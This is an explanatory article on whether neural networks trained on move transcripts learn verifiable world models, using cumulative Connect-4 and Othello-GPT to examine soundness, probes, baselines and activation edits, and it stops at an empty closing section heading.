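# Can a world model learned from data alone be verified as accurate?

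## What it means for a learned model to match the true rules

A neural network can learn to produce legal moves in a board game from transcripts of earlier games. Researchers give it lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and train it to predict the next move. Other researchers have done the same with the turns of taxi rides and the positions of planets. The true rules behind these records are the rules of the game, the street plan and the law of gravity. Whether the network has encoded them, and whether anyone can confirm it, depends first on what counts as a match. The literature contains several standards, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

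Such a network may have acquired what is usually called a *world model*, meaning whatever in a system represents the states of its environment and the rules by which they change. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the term often means a component that engineers deliberately build to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. A network that learns from transcripts has no such component, so any world model it contains formed as a by-product of prediction.

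The network is trained on *next-token prediction*. A token is one item of the transcript, such as a move or a turn. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. The network can generate a whole sequence by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the tokens so far, and repeating. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formally describes how these repeated predictions define a probability for every complete sequence.

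Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position from the lists at that position and earlier ones, and the last layer produces the probabilities. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, depend on the input, while the parameters, the weights that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. The chess networks trained in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), for example, have 12 layers, 768 activations per position and 86 million parameters.

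A network that large can memorise a great deal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the standard precaution of keeping some examples out of training and testing the network on them. The share of those examples it gets right is its held-out accuracy.

The standard formal representation of the rules is a *finite automaton*, which has finitely many states, a start state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and input. A state includes everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position and whose turn it is, and the inputs are moves. An illegal move leads to a reject state, from which the game cannot continue.

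### Soundness, completeness and exact recovery

Let a history s be any legal sequence of moves from the start. Let T(s) be the set of next moves that the true rules allow after s, and N(s) the set that the network allows. We can define three properties using these two sets.

- *Soundness*: N(s) ⊆ T(s) for every s. The network never produces a move that the rules forbid.
- *Completeness*: T(s) ⊆ N(s) for every s. The network allows every move that the rules allow.
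- *Exact recovery*: N(s) = T(s) for every s.

A chess program that gives only one legal move for each position is sound but very incomplete, because it leaves out the other legal moves. A program that lets any piece go anywhere is complete, but it is unsound because it also allows illegal moves.

A network can recover the rules exactly without perfectly matching the true distribution over games, because T(s) and N(s) are only sets. For example, it could recover the rules of chess and still be very bad at guessing which legal move a strong player would choose. A close statistical match also doesn't guarantee exact recovery, because a network's distribution can be very close to the true one and still give a little probability to illegal games.

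A trained transformer gives every token some positive probability, so if "allows" is taken literally, every network is complete and none is sound. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore treat any token with a probability below a cut-off, 0.01 in their main experiments, as disallowed. Balogh and Jelasity object that such a threshold is ad hoc. They look only at the move the network would play, and call the network sound if that move is legal after every legal history. Their version needs no cut-off, but a network could satisfy it while putting nearly half its probability on illegal moves.

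Balogh and Jelasity also have a theoretical reason for leaving completeness aside. They cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that no learner can, in general, identify the true rules from samples, even when a finite automaton generates the data. They also cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a learner can at least come to generate only valid sequences. Gold's theorem applies to a learner that must succeed whatever the rules are, so it does not show that a particular network has failed to recover the rules of a particular game.

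### Why nearly exact prediction can be far from recovery

Vafa and colleagues define recovery over whole continuations. After every history, the network must be able to generate exactly those that the automaton accepts. They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, meaning that the network and the rules agree about which moves can come next after every history. A continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in the position reached so far, and the network can generate it exactly when each move has positive probability given the moves before it. Agreement about every next move therefore implies agreement about every continuation. The converse holds because a single move is a continuation of length one.

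A network whose predicted next move is legal 99 percent of the time may still be far from having learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues constructed a game to show this, which they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows. A disk may go into any column that still has room. Four in a row doesn't end the game, which continues for 7n moves until the grid is full. The state is just the number of disks in each column.

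A predictor that ignores the history and gives every column probability 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks and is full at only one of those 1,001 counts. The share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 0.993, and in those states every move is legal.

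By the definitions above, this predictor is complete, since it never excludes a legal move. It fails soundness only where some column is full. But the only moves the game forbids are drops into a full column, so the predictor has learned none of the rules, yet it loses less than one percentage point. The failure is much clearer over a whole game, since seven thousand random drops make a legal game only if each column receives exactly 1,000, which happens about once in 10¹¹ attempts.

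The proposition and the example are compatible because "exact" refers to every history, while accuracy is an average over a sample of states or histories. That average weights each state by how often it appears in the sample, and a rule may matter only in states that rarely appear. A single next move also reveals little about the state behind it. An empty grid and one with 500 disks in the first column allow the same seven moves, and the shortest sequence that is legal from the empty grid but illegal from the other is 501 drops into that column. A network that treated the two positions as identical would still predict a legal next move in both. Vafa and colleagues therefore built tests that compare pairs of histories over longer continuations.

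Cumulative Connect-4 is an extreme case, chosen because its rules forbid almost nothing. In chess, most conceivable moves are illegal in any given position, so a uniform guesser would fail at once, and a high rate of legal moves is better evidence that a network has learned something about the board. But a high rate doesn't show that the network has learned the rarer rules. For example, a player may not castle once the king has moved, even if the king has returned to its square. A network that had missed this rule could still score almost perfectly on ordinary games.

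### Outputs, encodings and use

People who say that a network "has a world model" usually mean something about its internals as well as its outputs. This involves three separate claims: that the outputs obey the rules, that the activations encode the state, and that the network uses this encoding to compute its outputs. Each claim needs different evidence. To test the first, researchers check outputs against the rules. To test the second, they use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the contents of a square, from the activations. To test the third, they use an intervention, which deliberately changes the activations, and check whether the outputs change accordingly.

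A model can predict correctly without encoding the world, encode the world without using that encoding, or use an accurate encoding and still make wrong predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. It would be odd to say that the table models the game. The paper also describes the opposite case, a network whose activations fall into two parts, one that encodes the world and another that alone determines the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this in the language model Qwen3 14B. Probes could often recover which broader category a concept belongs to, but edits along the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. *World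 Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a network that contains and uses an accurate street map but still sometimes makes illegal turns.

Li and colleagues wrote their criteria for the two inner claims, using a robot vacuum cleaner as their example. A camera, α, turns the real living room, W, into an image, X, and a control network turns the image into motor commands, Y. The network can be split into two halves. The first, f₁, turns the image into a set of activations, Z, and the second, f₂, turns those activations into the motor commands. The diagram is a row, X → Z → Y, with W below X and an arrow for α pointing up from W to X.

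Underneath Z, next to W, goes M, a simple floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. Two routes now lead from the room to the floor plan. The direct route, φ, is what a person would do who looked at the room and marked the robot's place on the plan. The other route goes up through the camera, across to the activations, and down again by a readout function, g. The activations contain the world model M if both routes always arrive at the same mark:

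φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In a transformer, Z can be the activations at all positions in one layer, since all information from the input has to pass through them to reach the output.

Without further limits, almost any network would satisfy this condition, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the robot's position from the raw image without the network's help. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. For g, these are often linear functions, which only weight and add their inputs. They then add two conditions to exclude trivial world models.

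A world model is *learned*, in this sense, only if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input data. Cumulative Connect-4 fails this test. If each move is written as seven numbers, with a one for the chosen column and zeros elsewhere, adding up the moves gives the number of disks in every column. Finding column counts inside a network trained on this game therefore wouldn't show that it had learned a world model, because addition alone can extract them from the transcript.

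The same worry applies to language models. Researchers had decoded the coordinates of cities from the activations of Llama-2 and taken this as a sign of an internal map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words occur near each other and involve no processing of context. On a set of 39,585 places, these vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variance in coordinates, against 88 to 91 percent for Llama-2. Llama-2 did better, but a good part of the apparent map was already present in the patterns of which words occur together.

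A similar condition applies to the output. The world model must be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function should compute M from the output Y. If the task is to name the mood of a review, the network has to encode mood, so finding that encoding is not a discovery.

The last consideration is whether the network uses its world model. Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if M determines at least some varying aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines the output entirely. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit in this network that tracked whether the writer was pleased. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at another made the text unfavourable. The unit therefore had a causal role, though it could hardly determine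 which letter came next.

A causal role may also be confined to one task or setting. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding defines use relative to a task, so the system must use the information in its activations to perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about what a system represents less general and so less explanatory. But experiments to verify a network support the narrower claim. For example, an intervention that works on ordinary games shows that the network uses its board encoding in those games.

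The criteria cover only how a network represents the present state, because Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet every criterion, with a correct board in its activations that drives its moves, and still apply a wrong rule to that board, so finding the state inside a network does not establish soundness.

### A rulebook and a world

Soundness and completeness both refer to T(s), the moves that the true rules allow, so checking either requires knowing T(s). Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their tests assume a known automaton, and they leave worlds with unknown rules to future work. Balogh and Jelasity drop the restriction to finite automata, but they also need access to the true rules.

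Engineers have long used separate terms for these two situations. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, written for people who simulate the flow of air and other fluids, defines *verification* as determining that a program "accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model". *Validation* is determining how far the model is "an accurate representation of the real world" for its intended uses. A program that correctly solves equations that describe the air badly can pass the first check and fail the second. A network trained on transcripts has no developer's description, so in the game experiments the experimenter uses the game's published rules instead. Those rules also define the game completely, so the two checks coincide, as they would not for a river or a robot arm.

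In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that models of natural systems cannot be verified, meaning shown to be true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, where every component has been independently established as correct. A groundwater model is never closed. It needs values for the permeability of rock that nobody has measured everywhere, and the existing measurements rest on assumptions. When such a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, though it may be hard to say what. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

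Their paper discusses how some hydrologists split their data in two, tuned the model on one part, and called it "verified" if its output matched the other. In machine learning, this is a test of held-out accuracy. Oreskes and colleagues reject the word "verified" and propose *confirmation* instead, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of the observations. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), illustrates why variety matters with the example of a traffic model, which should be tested on data from rush hour and not from a quiet Sunday morning.

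Even with the rulebook, a tester can search a learned chess model for violations for years without proving that there are none, because chess has far too many possible game histories to try. But the rulebook lets the tester check the model on any history they choose, including one that has never occurred. A tester who has only data must wait for a new case to happen, or make it happen, before checking the model on it.

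Some checks of a learned model don't require knowing the true rules. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) study networks that control simulated pendulums and arms, often from camera images. They call a world model faithful if predicting the next encoding gives the same result as letting the world advance one step and encoding what the camera then shows, and if two different physical states never share an encoding. Recordings alone are enough to test the first condition, but a network that encoded every scene as the same point would pass that test perfectly. To look for lost information, the researchers compared the encodings with the true positions and velocities, which they had because a simulator had produced the images.

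## Othello: reading a board from a network trained on move lists

In a board game, as in a simulator, researchers can compare a network's encodings with the true state, because the rules and the moves played determine the position. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

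Empty squares are easy to find from a list of moves because discs never leave the board. They are the squares outside the centre four that the list doesn't mention. The colours of the discs are much harder to find, because one move can flip discs in several directions and the same disc can flip many times. A person would normally have to replay the game to find the colour of a disc after forty moves.

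### The network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 activations per position. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data indicates that C4 is next to B4, that there is a board, or that two players take turns. (A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, did less well.)

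On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorising whole games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. Some test positions may have occurred in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the network receives only the moves, not the positions.

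The 0.01 percent figure covers only the network's top prediction, which is also what Balogh and Jelasity use to judge soundness. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. It stayed low for most of the game but rose with the number of moves, to 7.1 percent at move 58. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found 34 illegal top predictions in 58,992 positions, so the network is very close to sound on random games, but not completely sound. Just after a missed turn, the share of legal predictions fell to 98.67 percent, perhaps because the transcript doesn't mark missed turns and the network has to infer them from the position.

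### How a probe works

The network's predictions of legal moves are evidence only about its outputs. Li and colleagues used probes in a five-step procedure to find out whether its activations encode the board position.

1. Run many games through the trained network and record the activations at one layer after each move. Call this list of 512 numbers x.
2. Play the same moves through a program that follows the rules, and label each of the 64 squares black, white or empty.
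3. For each square, fit a classifier that predicts the label from x. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Test the classifier on activations that played no part in the fitting.
5. Do all of this again with an untrained network, whose parameters are still random.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W is a grid of weights with 512 columns and three rows, one for each label. Multiplying it by x gives three scores, each a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each row of W can be pictured as a direction in activation space, and the score for a label measures how far x points in that direction. A linear probe for the whole board therefore consists of 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

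Li and colleagues also fitted a two-layer probe, p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The extra layer lets the probe compute functions that no weighted sum can, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

Step 5 includes an untrained network because even random parameters pass on some information about the moves, which a probe can use. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong for about 53 percent of squares. Li and colleagues found the following error rates, in percent:

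| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, untrained network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
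| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error rate never fell below 20 percent and was only slightly lower on the trained network than on the untrained one. The two-layer probe's error rate fell to 1.7 percent in layer 7 of the trained network but stayed at about 26 percent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network probably encoded the board, but in a form more complicated than a set of directions.

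### Black and white, or mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and its parameters but changed the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". A black disc is "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly on 1,000 new games. With the old labels, a linear probe reached 75 percent and the two-layer probe reached 98.7 percent.

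Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu used similar labels in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They explain that the labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other side, the legal moves would be the same.

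Simple algebra can explain why the linear probe failed on the old labels. Suppose the activations encode two values, m and t, where m is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m = t. A linear probe for "black" would need weights a, b and c such that am + bt + c is positive when m = t and negative when m ≠ t. Adding the two cases in which m = t gives 2c > 0, and adding the two in which m ≠ t gives 2c < 0, so no such weights exist. A two-layer probe can identify black discs because its first layer can detect each of the two cases in which m = t and its second layer can combine them.

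This also explains the linear probe's 75 percent accuracy with black and white labels. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 74 percent of the time, so the linear probe had found little more than the empty squares.

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Careful researchers using one set concluded that the network had no simple encoding of the board, but probing with the other set showed that it did. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a property, because the experimenter may have described the property in terms that don't match the network's own encoding.

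Some evidence for the new labels doesn't depend on probes. Transformer layers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier moves in the sequence. Nanda and colleagues found heads that drew only on the current player's earlier moves, and others that drew only on the opponent's. The labels also work beyond standard Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of the game. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs disappear from the board. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate in every variant. Because the same list of moves leads to different positions under different rules, this suggests that each network tracked the position under the rules of its own game.

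### Whether the probe does the work

As in the robot vacuum cleaner example, an accurate probe may be computing the board rather than finding it in the network's activations. The moves determine the board completely, so a powerful enough probe could replay the game from activations that only preserved the list of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the two-layer probes of 2022. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which partly answers the concern. But a trained network might encode the moves in a form that makes the board easier to compute, without representing the board itself, and the probe could do the remaining computation.

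Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do alone. They were studying ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted the part of speech of each word from a list of 45. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

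selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it did nearly as well on the meaningless control task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, presents the same formula.

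Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The best strategy in that task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorises, but a probe may also succeed by other means. This matters for Othello because most positions after the opening occur only once, so memorising them would help a probe very little. The more serious possibility is that the probe guesses most of the board from simple facts about the moves.

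Garg's study measures how far such guessing can go. It places every probe between two reference points. The *floor* is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers reach from a simple description of the input, without using the network at all. The *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's score becomes the share of the headroom that it recovers:

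U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is 100 percent, because the moves determine the board. Garg calculated floors from three descriptions. A classifier given only the move number and the square's location labels 62 percent of squares correctly. Adding the last few moves raises this to 66 percent. Adding whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago raises it to about 80 percent. This last description gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so the gap between this floor and the ceiling is due to flips. Garg then fitted new probes and compared them with this floor.

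| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than the floor, which came from a classifier with no access to the network. The probe still fell slightly short when Garg used only linear classifiers for the floor, so the reason isn't that the floor came from a more powerful kind of classifier. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered nearly all of the headroom, which it could not have done unless the activations contained a great deal of information about flips in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

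The 45 percent for the nonlinear probe may be too low. Garg fitted each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original study used, and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. The best two-layer probe of Li and colleagues was right for 98.3 percent of squares, which would be about nine tenths of the same headroom. The nonlinear probe plausibly needs many examples because it has to learn to combine ownership with the turn. If so, the critics were partly right about the 2022 probes, because the probes themselves computed the translation from "mine" to "black". The harder part, the flipping, was already in the activations.

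The scores in the table still depend on the baseline. Garg points out that a classifier using a rule of thumb to guess flips would raise the baseline and lower every score. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, which can do very little step-by-step computation. Nanda and colleagues note that even eight layers are too few to apply up to sixty moves one after another. The network must therefore compute the colours some other way. A probe can show that the colours are present in the network, but not how the network computes them or whether its method works for every legal game.

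The encoding is also imperfect. A probe with 99.6 percent accuracy per square gets on average one square wrong in every four positions, which falls short of the much stricter standard of exact recovery. Some of these errors may come from the probe and others from the network, and the accuracy alone is not enough to tell which are which.

### Comparing networks without labels

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They criticise probes for picking up accidental correlations and revealing little about how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the ability to predict legal moves is not limited to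 one design. Error rates were higher, from 2.8 to 6.2 percent, when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

Yuan and Søgaard then ran the same games through two models, found the linear map that best carried the first model's activations onto the second's, and measured how closely the mapped activations pointed in the same direction as the second model's. On random games, the similarities ranged from about 73 to 97 percent. They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes.

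That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The six models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions were still illegal 27 to 38 percent of the time, so they did not share a correct grasp of the rules. The similarities also need a baseline, because even random directions reached a similarity of 0.68 when Chawla and colleagues rotated sets of probe directions to match each other. That figure depends on the number of directions and the size of the network, so it doesn't carry over directly, but Yuan and Søgaard's table of similarities has no corresponding figure for untrained models. Their method avoids the choice of labels, but it therefore never compares the activations with a real board, and two networks could agree closely because they had learned the same error.

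### Structure that a list of directions leaves out

Even a successful linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions. "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" are as separate as any other pair. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that builds the directions from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels, along with a linear map M that turns the activations x into a small grid of numbers, B. The score for label c on square s is

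score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, with B = M(x)

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per label. It was 99 percent accurate with 57.5 percent as many parameters as the linear probe. A linear probe compressed to the same size by a standard method was only 85 percent accurate, so simple compression doesn't explain how this probe could be smaller and still accurate.

The vectors for the squares partly reflected the layout of the board. Roughly 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To check whether the probe's design had produced this pattern, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and label had its own random code. With these activations,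 the distances accounted for 24 percent of the variation. So part of the pattern comes from the probe and the positions, and the rest seems to come from the network, which had received the squares as arbitrary symbols. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores the board as squares and labels joined in this way. They also acknowledge that using such a probe requires knowing in advance what structure to look for.

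### Properties nobody has labelled

The same limitation applies to simpler probes. After their success with "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues labelled each square according to whether the latest move had flipped it. A linear probe found this too, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed flips and false alarms) of up to 97 out of 100. They call the encoding unexpected. The probes for black, white and empty squares had not detected it, although it was already in the network.

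Cao and colleagues turned from board positions to rules, sorting illegal moves into three classes: discs placed on occupied squares, discs that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes trained on these labels could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the classes apart. The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this detector scored the illegal one as more anomalous about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It reached about 75 percent with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features. The detector still needed 2,000 legal games to establish what a normal shift looks like, so it relied on someone who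 could recognise a legal game.

In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, Belinkov concludes that probes are mainly useful when researchers already expect certain properties to matter. A probe can find only what someone has labeled, and in Othello the labels came from a program that followed the true rules. If the network also relies on a shortcut that works in nearly all random games but fails in a few unusual ones, a probe for the contents of squares could score 99.6 percent without revealing the shortcut.

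## Othello: testing whether the network uses the board it encodes

Researchers test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes find in its activations by editing that board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match the edited board. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit.

### Changing one square

Suppose the game so far has left a white disc on E6. Li and colleagues made the network continue as if that disc were black.

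1. Give the network the list of moves and let it compute up to a chosen layer.
2. Apply the two-layer probe to the activations x at the latest move, which gives a board B.
3. Write down a board B′ that is the same as B except that E6 is black.
4. Adjust x in small steps until the probe gives B′ instead of B.
5. Let the network compute the next layer from the adjusted activations, repeat step 4 there, and continue in this way to the last layer.
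6. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that the rules allow on B′.

Each adjustment in step 4 has the form

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′, the derivative gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same calculation, but it changes the probe's weights and keeps the activations fixed.

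Step 5 is necessary because later layers keep bringing in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4, but one layer later the probe again showed the disc's original colour. The flip lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. The network evidently doesn't compute the board once and then rely on that copy alone.

Li and colleagues tested 2,000 edits, only half of which produced boards that could occur in a legal game. A board with a gap in the central four squares, for example, is impossible because those squares hold discs from the start. To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, N, and took the N moves to which the network gave the highest probability. The error is the number of illegal moves among those N plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

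With the edits, the network's predictions had an average error of 0.12 on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without them. Both lists contain N moves, so each illegal move on the network's list displaces one legal move and adds two to the error. An average of 0.12 therefore means 0.06 wrong moves per board, so at least 94 percent of the possible boards had no error. The same calculation gives at least 97 percent for the impossible boards.

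The impossible boards are the more informative half of the test. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow. But each edit changed only one square of a board from an actual game, so the test provides little evidence about boards that differ more from normal play. The score also takes N, the number of legal moves, from the rules, so it doesn't show whether the network clearly separates the lowest-ranked legal move from the highest-ranked illegal one.

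Neel Nanda used a much simpler edit in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. With the labels "mine" and "yours", each square has a single direction d in activation space that separates the two. Taking d to have length one, c = x · d measures how far the activations point towards "mine". The edit reverses this number and multiplies it by a chosen factor k:

x′ = x − (1 + k)c d

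This leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the experiment with similar edits and reports near-perfect results, with the network predicting only moves legal on the edited board. The edit's simplicity matters because a complicated edit might itself help find the new legal moves, which reversing one number can hardly do.

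Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues took the network's top move, edited each square in turn, and recorded how far the probability of that move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because a strong player's choice depends on much more than legality.

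A network could still hold a second copy of the board that these edits miss. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for one by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, which they regard as chance. The figure presumably gives the three labels equal weight, since always answering "empty" would score above 33 percent on ordinary positions. This result makes a second linear copy at that point in the network unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a nonlinear one. The network can also rebuild the board from the moves, as C4 showed.

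### One neuron at work

The edits show that the network uses its board, but not how it computes the board. Singh and colleagues build on a 2024 analysis by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that each cover a small part of the board. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure.

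Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons as well as attention heads. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. It then multiplies a fixed list of 512 numbers by the result and adds the product to the activations. If that list points in the direction that encodes "C4 is theirs", the neuron moves the encoded board towards that state when it is active.

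Lin and colleagues describe neuron 421 in layer 1. (They number the eight layers from 0 to 7, as do the other studies of neurons and rule violations below.) The neuron roughly follows this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

Suppose white plays A4 when B4 and C4 hold black discs and D4 holds a white one. This traps the two black discs, which flip to white. Black moves next, so all three squares belong to the opponent from black's point of view, and the neuron's output is correct. Suppose instead that D4 is empty and white's move is legal because it traps discs in another direction. B4 and C4 stay black, but the neuron still moves them towards "theirs" because it responds only to whether they are occupied. Later layers then have to correct the mistake, and Lin and colleagues found that they usually take longer to settle on the right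 board in such cases.

The rule also applies only to these four squares, and the same arrangement one row along needs other neurons. A programmer would write one procedure for flipping discs and reuse it across the whole board after every move. A transformer can't easily do this, because information flows only from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 5 contains the finished board after move 20, only layers 6 and 7 can use it when the network processes move 21, and the board after move 21 should already be complete by those layers. Adding up many quick, partly reliable guesses is a reasonable way around this limit.

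### Finding rules in neurons automatically

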